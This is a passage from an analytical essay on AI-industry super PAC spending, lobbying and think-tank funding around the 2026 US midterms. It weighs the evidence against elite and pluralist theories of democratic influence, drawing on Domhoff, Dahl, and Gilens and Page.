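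| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), $260,000 | Scott Singer (Republican), $857,000 | Moskowitz won, 51.5 to 46.4 per cent |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (Republican), $590,000 | None | Flint lost, 45.7 to 51.5 per cent |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (Republican), over $500,000 | None | Buckhout lost, 46.8 to 50.1 per cent |

In these races, Leading the Future's side won one of four and Public First won one of two, so Leading the Future did worse despite its better overall record. The sample is tiny, and adding races could change the result. For example, Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, won a swing district there with Public First's help.

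Party explains the results better than AI money does. A Democrat faced a Republican in four of the five races, and the Democrat won all four, whichever network had paid for advertisements. Researchers could better test the effect of AI money by predicting each candidate's vote from the district's past results and the national swing to the Democrats, then checking whether candidates with AI money beat the prediction by more than similar candidates without it. They would also need polls from before the advertisements ran, because donors may give to candidates who are already gaining or who are in trouble.

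A comparison limited to November would still miss most of the money. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to UA.News, and about $10 million on the general election, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In a district that one party always wins, the primary decides who goes to Congress. Domhoff, writing about money in general, concedes that the candidate with the most money does not always win, but argues that a lack of money can stop a candidate in the primary, before most voters have a say.

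By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Some of the winners probably had no serious opponent. A fair test of whether the spending mattered would use only primaries in which polls showed a close race before the network started spending.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

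The most expensive contest between the networks was the primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Think Big attacked him over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the federal immigration agency, rather than over his AI law. Bores said he had left Palantir because of that work. He also pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was a donor to Leading the Future.

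In June 2026 Bores finished second in the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote. Published figures for the spending differ:

- Sataua gives more than $8.1 million by Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million by Public First for him, or $23.1 million together.
- Sledge gives $21.3 million for the same two networks.
- Fortune (2026) gives $27 million, made up of $8 million against Bores and $19 million for him.

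Fortune's figure is higher because it includes other groups that favour AI safety. Dream NYC, a group supporting Bores, had an Anthropic researcher as its only donor in 2025. Sataua's and Sledge's figures differ by $1.8 million, and they may have counted different committees or filings. By Sataua's and Fortune's figures, Bores's supporters outspent his AI industry opponents by roughly two to one, but he lost.

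Bores might have lost without the attacks, so his defeat does not prove that they worked. Even if they did, Leading the Future may have kept one supporter of AI regulation out of Congress only to get another. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and on election night he said he would not take his cues from either company.

The victory also hurt the network. It prompted safety advocates to organise, and the objections from Brockman's employees came afterwards. In October the investor Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the network's named donors, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

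### The Senate race in South Carolina

Senator Lindsey Graham died on 11 July 2026, and South Carolina's governor appointed his sister Darline, who had never held elected office, to serve out his term. Trump endorsed her for a full term, and on 25 August she narrowly won a Republican runoff against Ralph Norman, a five-term member of the House. Asked about Taiwan in a debate before the runoff, she said she was "not that informed on national security", according to WXXI News' *Sen. Darline Graham wins GOP nomination for U.S. Senate in South Carolina* (2026).

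AI money arrived as her lead in a safe Republican state disappeared. Sataua puts the total at $4,801,981 from American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC that supports data centres and has close links to Leading the Future. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports over $2 million from American Mission alone. NDTV Profit reports more than $4.1 million, which may be an earlier count of both groups.

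Graham's opponent, the paediatrician Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points in a state Trump had carried by 18 in 2024. The national swing to the Democrats explains only part of the change, because Graham also ran about ten points behind her own party's candidate for governor (Gioino 2026, *In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night*).

Something about Graham herself must have lost her votes, perhaps her inexperience, her association with data centres or both. Because she had several weaknesses, her result alone cannot prove that "being pro-data center can't help you", as Carson of Public First said it did. Polls from before and after Andrews started using the nickname would be better evidence. The race does show that $4.8 million was not enough to save a weak candidate in a bad year for her party.

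### Crypto and Musk

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares some of its donors and staff. In 2024, Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races. They backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races (85 per cent) where they spent at least $100,000.

Fairshake's record against one opponent is more informative than its win rate. In 2024 it spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of cryptocurrency, and he lost. When Brown ran again in Ohio in 2026, the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million against him, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, but he won. Since he won despite the higher spending, the national mood probably mattered more than the money in at least one of the two years.

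Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the midterms, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks spent together. The Straits Times reports that $205 million of it went into a failed effort to elect Ken Paxton in the Texas Senate race. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) puts Musk's Texas spending at about $224 million, but that figure includes spending on all the Republicans he supported there.

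The AI networks' accounts also understate what their donors spent. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mostly to Republicans, and only $50 million of that went to Leading the Future. Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, in September 2025. This was nearly a quarter of what it raised in the second half of that year (Schouten, 2026, *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*).

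Less than three months later, Trump issued his order against state AI laws. Brockman said he was supporting policies that "advance American innovation", but Trump would probably have issued much the same order without the money. The White House had already backed the ten-year ban on state laws in the summer, before Brockman gave anything. The gift may have given Brockman easier access to the president, but he already had plenty of that as the head of a leading developer.

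### Deterrence

Donors may want to frighten legislators as much as to replace them. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation said early in 2026 that members of both parties were scared that the AI industry would repeat what Fairshake had done in 2024. If a representative drops an AI bill to avoid being targeted as Alex Bores was, Leading the Future gets what it wants without spending anything. Win rates cannot measure this influence, because a legislator who gives in never becomes a target.

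Unspent money may therefore matter too. Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million left, according to Stan, and says it will spend in the 2028 campaign.

The midterms may have weakened the threat. Wiener and Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws, won seats in Congress. Alex Jacquez of the advocacy group Groundwork Collective now expects members to fear voters who want AI rules more than they fear the industry's money. Sam Altman, whose company's president had paid for much of the spending, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Altman and Jacquez both had reasons to play down the money's effect. The spending had become embarrassing to OpenAI, and Jacquez wants legislators to be bold.

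A researcher could test for deterrence by comparing what legislators did before and after the Bores primary. Legislators who expected a difficult primary had more to fear from Leading the Future than those in secure seats. If they withdrew AI bills or took their names off them more often than legislators in secure seats did, deterrence would be a plausible explanation. Interviews with their staff could then rule out other explanations, such as a change of committee.

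The networks cannot count on the candidates they helped either. After Leading the Future paid for his advertisements, Donalds supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat among the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom it supported with nearly $600,000, stressed preserving American innovation, which is closer to the network's position. But he may have already held that view and received the money because of it.

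### Lobbying

Even a Congress full of sceptics can fail to regulate AI companies, because a bill needs the approval of both houses and the president. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation also needs 60 votes in the Senate. It is therefore easier for lobbyists to stop a bill than to get one passed.

Companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Each spent roughly $3 million in 2025. Nvidia's spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to several million dollars in 2025. Meta reported about $24 million for 2024, but it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

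These are small sums for such companies, and Public First spent about five times as much on Bores alone as Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in 2025. But cheap lobbying can still be effective, because a company's lobbyists can offer technical knowledge that congressional staff lack and that costs the company little to supply.

The disclosures also omit much of what a researcher needs. They list the bills and subjects a company lobbied on, but not which side it took. An executive who spends less than a fifth of his working time on lobbying need not register as a lobbyist, so Jensen Huang could talk to Trump about chip exports without being named in them. Those talks may have been Nvidia's most successful lobbying, and they would have cost the company little beyond his travel.

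### Who pays for the experts?

Domhoff would expect lobbying records to miss the more important influence. He distinguishes the "special-interest process", in which companies lobby for their own narrow concerns, from the "policy-planning process", in which corporate-funded foundations, think tanks and discussion groups develop policies for business in general. Their members then take the ideas to the White House, congressional committees and leading newspapers. A bill's supporters may have spent years agreeing on its contents before it appears.

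Think tanks supply a great deal of what officials read. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) analysed about two million American policy documents from 1998 to 2021. When government bodies cited documents that drew on scientific research, they cited think tanks more often than they cited other government bodies or international organisations. Congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. This suggests that legislators often choose experts who already agree with them, which limits how far a funder can change their minds. However, the documents cover all kinds of policy, and most predate the politics of frontier AI.

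The main philanthropic funder of AI policy work is Coefficient Giving, whose money comes largely from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it helped fund the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs a fellowship that places technology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy also gave the research organisation RAND more than $15 million in 2023, the year RAND staff helped with President Biden's executive order on AI.

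Politico reported both connections that year. Critics accused a billionaire's foundation of steering Washington's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that its funders have no say in choosing or placing fellows. RAND says its funders do not determine its findings, and most of its money comes from government.

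These replies address the charge that the foundation gave orders, but the foundation could have influence without giving any. It decides which kind of expertise to pay for, and a congressional office with no AI specialist of its own may rely heavily on a fellow. To find out whether fellows make a difference, a researcher could compare the AI bills an office sponsored before, during and after a fellowship. Offices that applied for a fellow and did not get one would make a good comparison group, because they were also interested in AI.

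Coefficient Giving only partly fits Domhoff's model. Its money comes from a technology fortune, and it has ties to the developer Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company, and Coefficient's co-founder Holden Karnofsky later joined it. But the network Domhoff describes develops policies that suit business in general, whereas several groups that Coefficient has funded want audits and other duties that most large developers have resisted.

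David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, offered a different explanation in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was exaggerating the dangers of AI to obtain rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exemptions for small companies, and California's SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have supported that law to hurt start-ups, though it could still gain if the law held back its large competitors.

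Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share research and good practice on safety. It resembles the discussion groups Domhoff describes, and the companies could use it to settle their differences before legislators act. But they still disagreed in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on SB 53.

### Competition, or a quarrel within one class?

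A pluralist would see the two super PAC networks as evidence of competition. Both have money, neither got everything it wanted, and legislators heard opposing arguments from people who understand the technology. Dahl thought voters have more influence when leaders disagree in this way.

An elite theorist would reply that voters heard from two factions of the same class. The donors on both sides made their fortunes in technology, and both networks promote AI but disagree about how much to regulate its development. Domhoff found a similar split between moderate conservatives and ultraconservatives in the older policy-planning network, but did not think the division stopped business from getting its way on most issues.

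Domhoff's history also shows that outsiders can gain from such a split. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gave many American workers the right to organise. In his account, it passed because northern and southern business interests disagreed, and southern Democrats supported it only after its sponsors left out farm and domestic workers. If AI politics works the same way, unions and consumer groups will win strong rules only when one of the technology camps joins them, and the laws will leave out whatever that camp cannot accept.

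This prediction could be wrong. Congress or a large state might pass a law that both networks opposed, such as strict limits on building data centres, at the urging of residents and unions with no technology money behind them. That would favour the pluralist view. The elite theorist would have the better case if such proposals had wide public support but never got a hearing, while every AI law that passed had the approval of at least one network. Researchers would have to check when the network gave its approval, since a company may endorse a popular bill only because it expects the bill to pass anyway.

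It also matters who wins. Domhoff says that when an industry loses in Washington, it usually loses to another industry. The Senate's vote against the ten-year ban on state AI laws is an exception. Anthropic opposed the ban, but so did many state officials, and the ban would probably have failed even without Anthropic's opposition.

The new Congress's vote on preemption will be another test, because each network supported both Democrats and Republicans who are now members. If they vote with their parties regardless of who paid for their advertisements, the networks will have had little influence on the vote. If members of the same party split according to which network backed them, researchers will need to check what those members had said about state AI laws before they received any support.

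## How much influence do broad publics have?

Members of Congress might also vote on preemption as their constituents want, whatever their party or donors prefer. The best-known study of whether national policy follows ordinary citizens' wishes is a 2014 article by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They compared what average citizens, richer citizens and interest groups wanted with what the US government then did, and estimated that average citizens had almost no independent influence.

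### A national test of the elite and pluralist views

Gilens and his assistants collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a specific change in policy. They then checked whether each change happened within four years. They estimated the views of average citizens from respondents in the middle of the income distribution, and those of the economic elite from respondents at the 90th percentile, whose households received about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars.

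To measure interest groups' positions, they took groups that *Fortune* magazine had ranked as powerful and added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. They then calculated an index for each proposal:

I = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

F is the number of groups in favour and O is the number opposed. A group with a mild view counts as half. Because of the logarithms, a second group on one side adds more than an eleventh group does.

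Gilens and Page first estimated how closely policy followed each set of preferences alone. They then put all three sets in one model to estimate the effect of each while holding the other two constant.

| Whose preferences | Estimate alone | Estimate with all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The estimate of 0.03 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the other preferences held constant, a proposal had an 18 per cent chance of adoption when one in five affluent people favoured it and a 45 per cent chance when four in five did. The chance was about 30 per cent whether few or many average citizens were in favour.

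If these estimates are right, the indirect influence that Dahl attributed to voters hardly exists in national politics. But the estimates do not confirm Mills's theory, because Gilens and Page measured income, and Mills's elite consisted of people in top posts.

### How often do the middle and the rich disagree?

Average and affluent citizens usually want the same things, so it is hard to tell which group the government is following. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey errors. Bashir (2015) tested Gilens and Page's method on artificial data with the same correlation, in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over 20 per cent of trials, the method estimated average citizens' influence as essentially zero.

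Bashir also stressed that the model explains little of the variation in outcomes. Its R-squared is 0.074, so all three sets of preferences together account for about 7 per cent of it. Even when neither income group favoured a change, it happened 23 per cent of the time.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, used the same data but compared the majority position in each income group. The middle-income and high-income majorities agreed on 89.6 per cent of the proposals and disagreed on the other 185.

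| Who favoured the proposal | Adopted | Not adopted | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle, but not the rich | 20 | 58 | 26 per cent |
| The rich, but not the middle | 40 | 67 | 37 per cent |

The rich got their way in 98 of these cases (53 per cent) and the middle in 87 (47 per cent), which is far from domination by the rich. But 67 of the middle's wins came when proposals it opposed failed, and many proposals fail in Washington no matter who opposes them. The adoption rates are therefore more informative than the total wins, and they show a modest advantage for the rich.

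Gilens had tried to address the overlap another way, by looking only at proposals on which support differed between income groups by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that this creates Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in each part of the data disappears when a researcher combines the parts.

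Suppose, for example, that among proposals the affluent like more than the poor do, the chance of adoption rises from 40 to 55 per cent as support among the poor rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Among proposals the affluent like less than the poor do, it rises from 25 to 40 per cent as support among the poor rises from 50 to 80 per cent. In both sets, proposals are more likely to be adopted when more poor people support them, but a line fitted to all these figures together is flat, so the poor appear to have no influence.

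The paradox does not prove that the poor and the affluent have equal influence. In the example, a proposal that half of the poor support has a 55 per cent chance of being adopted if the affluent like it more than the poor do, and a 25 per cent chance if they like it less. Enns accepts that Gilens's data cannot show which income group the government responds to. When he treats the public as a whole and accounts for interest groups, he finds that policy follows public opinion.

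### Why agreement is not influence

In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns asked why people in the middle do not elect politicians who would represent them better. He answered that policy already ends up about where it would if officials represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens agreed that the question was crucial, but replied that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, responded that this finding came from only 5.1 per cent of the proposals. If the middle had done as well as the affluent on those, only about 20 policies would have been different in more than two decades.

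That is a good reason not to exaggerate what middle-income Americans have lost, but it does not show that they have influence. Dahl's man on the street corner commands drivers to keep to the right, but they would do so anyway. Similarly, a government that does what the middle class wants may be following someone else. If it were following the affluent and they changed their minds, the middle class would stop getting what it wanted and could do little about it.

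Page argues that multimillionaires and billionaires want quite different things from average people, according to the Center for Political Studies at the University of Michigan. But Enns points out that a family at the 90th income percentile could be two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, so Gilens and Page's 1,779 questions cannot measure how much influence very rich people such as Marc Andreessen and Dustin Moskovitz have on AI policy.

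### What Americans want done about AI

Surveys of American adults in 2024 and 2025 found wide support for regulating AI. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. In an August 2024 survey published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight per cent said not far enough and 21 per cent said too far.

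Americans are also more worried than hopeful about AI. In a June 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 adults, half were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections, reported by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters thought AI would harm society more than it would help.

A legislator could not tell from these answers how to vote on the FRONTIER Act. Someone who favours rules for "AI safety and data security" may be thinking of stolen bank details, fake videos or a catastrophe, and the Gallup question did not cover whether federal rules should override state ones.

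It is harder to say how much AI matters to voters compared with other issues. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone named AI. Lau and colleagues report that in the NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Concern had probably grown, but the two results are not comparable because Gallup's respondents had to think of AI themselves and rank it above everything else, while the exit poll's respondents only had to agree that it mattered.

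Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety since the Gallup survey, but this is weak evidence that it ignores voters, because even widely supported policy changes often don't happen. In the data that Bashir re-examined, changes that at least 80 per cent of middle-income Americans favoured took place only 47 per cent of the time, and changes with the same support among the affluent took place 52 per cent of the time.

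### Did voters give Congress a mandate on AI?

Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They gained six governorships, for a total of 30. Citing the exit poll, Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

But a vote for a party doesn't show which issues the voter cared about. People who voted Democratic may have cared about AI, prices, immigration or Donald Trump. Leading the Future and Public First had each backed candidates from both parties, so voters who wanted strict AI rules could not identify candidates who shared their view by party label alone.

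The exit poll does not solve this problem, because voters who said AI weighed heavily on their choice did not say in which direction. A construction worker who wants more data centres could give the same answer as a neighbour who wants none. The question also combined AI with data centres, so researchers cannot use it to separate fear of dangerous models from anger about electricity bills. To estimate the effect of AI on the result, they would need to know whether voters who mentioned it had switched parties since 2024 more often than similar voters who did not.

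However, voters can change AI policy without giving anyone a mandate. People who had never heard of preemption improved the prospects of Lori Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act by electing a Democratic House.

How Congress uses its new majority will also depend on disputes that few voters follow. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which could help write bills but has no power to vote them out of committee.

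### Data centres and other decisions that publics changed

Ordinary people have most clearly changed decisions about where companies build data centres. In Tucson, Arizona, residents packed public meetings in the summer of 2025 to oppose Project Blue, a data-centre complex that needed the city to annex its land so it could use city water. The county had already approved the sale of the land, but on 6 August the city council voted unanimously against the project. The developer then redesigned it to use air cooling instead of the city's water, and in December state regulators approved its electricity contract. The residents changed the project's design and kept it out of the city, but did not stop it.

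In October 2025, Kyrsten Sinema, a former US senator who co-chairs an industry coalition for AI infrastructure, lobbied the city of Chandler, near Phoenix, to approve a data centre while it could still set the terms, saying that federal preemption was coming. Residents objected, and the council unanimously rejected the project in December. This meets Dahl's condition of a real conflict, since the developer and the residents wanted opposite things. But Chandler had restricted data centres since 2022 after complaints about noise, so the council might have refused even if fewer residents had protested.

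Microsoft gave up a data centre site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025, before the village board's final vote, and cited the community's feedback. The company said it would look for another site in the area, and it continued to build a large data centre in nearby Mount Pleasant. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities had voted to restrict data centres by the time of the 2026 midterms.

The refusals fit poorly with Lindblom's theory, which predicts that governments will defer to companies that can easily invest elsewhere. One explanation is that a data centre employs few people once it is built, so a city loses less by turning one away than by turning away a factory. State governments, which compete for tax revenue and construction work, may be more willing to accept data centres.

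The residents also had advantages that people worried about AI models lack. They could picture the noise, the water use and the higher bills. They knew which officials would decide and when, and those officials could legally refuse. A rule about how a developer tests its models concerns a harm that may never happen and that people can't see around them. No town council can refuse permission to train a model, and a company that loses one site can train the same model somewhere else. Local opposition can therefore make AI development more expensive without affecting how developers test or release their models.

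Customers have occasionally changed a company's decision about a model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Later that month, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and a week afterwards the company announced parental controls.

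Both of Dahl's conditions seem to hold in the first case. In the second, OpenAI may already have been working on the controls, so the lawsuit may have affected only the timing. The subscribers' influence was temporary, because OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Commenting on draft rules

Anyone can comment on a rule proposed by a US federal agency, and the agency must consider the comments before it issues the final version. Agencies often also ask for comments before they have a draft. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 40 such requests about AI from ten agencies, which drew 13,698 comments.

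The study covers few ordinary citizens. It excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, including 8,327 from individuals, along with near-identical letters from organised campaigns. In one campaign, animation workers objected to AI companies' requests for special treatment under copyright law. Most people take part through letters like these, although excluding them made sense in a study of evidence.

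Tran and colleagues used AI models to find the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments. The table compares commenters after adjusting for comment length.

| Type of commenter | Sources cited, relative to a business |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times as many |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times as many |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times as many |
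| Individuals | 0.6 times as many |

Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. That conclusion is reasonable for cited information, but a developer that describes its own unpublished tests may tell an official more than anyone else without citing anything.

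The study cannot show what regulators used from the comments, because many of the requests have not led to a rule that could be compared with them. Research on other subjects gives some idea of how much influence comments have. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love thinks agencies often acknowledge comments to protect their rules in court. Other studies found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, that former environmental regulators valued comments with data and technical recommendations, and that mass campaigns had little measurable effect. Anyone can comment, but the process works best for people with time and expertise.

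### Who speaks for the public?

Most people have neither, so they depend on organisations to speak for them. In Gilens and Page's data, the positions of mass-membership groups correlated at only 0.12 with the preferences of average citizens. Unions and the retirement organisation AARP tended to want what average citizens wanted, while gun owners' groups tended to want the opposite. Business groups as a whole had more influence than membership groups, but Bashir points out that this was because there were more of them, and that an individual business group had about as much influence as an individual membership group.

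Unions give their members some control. American law requires unions to elect their officers by secret ballot, directly or through elected delegates, and many let members vote on contracts. In 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, members of the Writers Guild of America approved a contract that limited how film and television studios could use AI to write scripts. This is strong evidence of influence, since the studios had initially refused to negotiate such limits. However, the contract applies to companies that use AI, not those that develop frontier models.

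Unions have had less success with legislation. The California Labor Federation sponsored a bill to stop employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Union members had elected the leaders who wanted the bill, but probably not for their views on AI.

Supporters of consumer and advocacy groups usually have less control over those groups than union members have over their unions. They can stop giving money, but in many groups they do not elect the leaders or vote on policy. When such a group opposes preemption in the name of the public, surveys are better evidence of whether the public agrees than the size of the group's mailing list. The groups may still be useful to people who have never joined, because they read bills that almost nobody else reads. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, noticed that the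 FRONTIER Act had lost its protections for whistleblowers.

### Is it enough for leaders to anticipate voters?

Walker (1966), in *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy*, accused Dahl and other political scientists of being too comfortable with a passive public. His title is confusing because the "elitist theory" he attacked was held by pluralists such as Dahl, who opposed Mills. In this theory, leaders compete for votes and make policy, while citizens mostly attend to their private lives and judge the leaders at the next election.

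Walker thought this abandoned the main purpose of democracy. Earlier theorists such as John Stuart Mill had valued taking part in public affairs because it makes people more capable and responsible. If political scientists treat apathy as normal, or even as good for stability, they also stop asking what causes it. Dahl replied in the same issue of the journal that he had been describing how democracies work, not recommending that citizens stay passive.

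Data-centre disputes support Walker on the causes of apathy. Many people at the Tucson hearings would have looked apathetic a year earlier, but they took part once they had something specific to oppose and a council that could refuse it. People who are inactive on model safety may lack a similar opportunity rather than interest.

Dahl's account of indirect influence also has some support. In a passage from *Who Governs?* that Walker quotes, Dahl wrote that elected officials constantly keep in mind the "real or imagined preferences of constituents". Imagined preferences could affect AI policy. If legislators believe that the midterms gave them a mandate on AI, they may pass stricter rules even if most people voted for other reasons. The public would then have influence through legislators' beliefs about what voters want, and could lose it if lobbyists or pollsters changed those beliefs.

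Walker wanted citizens to help make policy, and a few AI companies have experimented with this. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the principles they favoured. The participants shaped a model more directly than voters have, but Anthropic chose the questions and could have ignored the answers.
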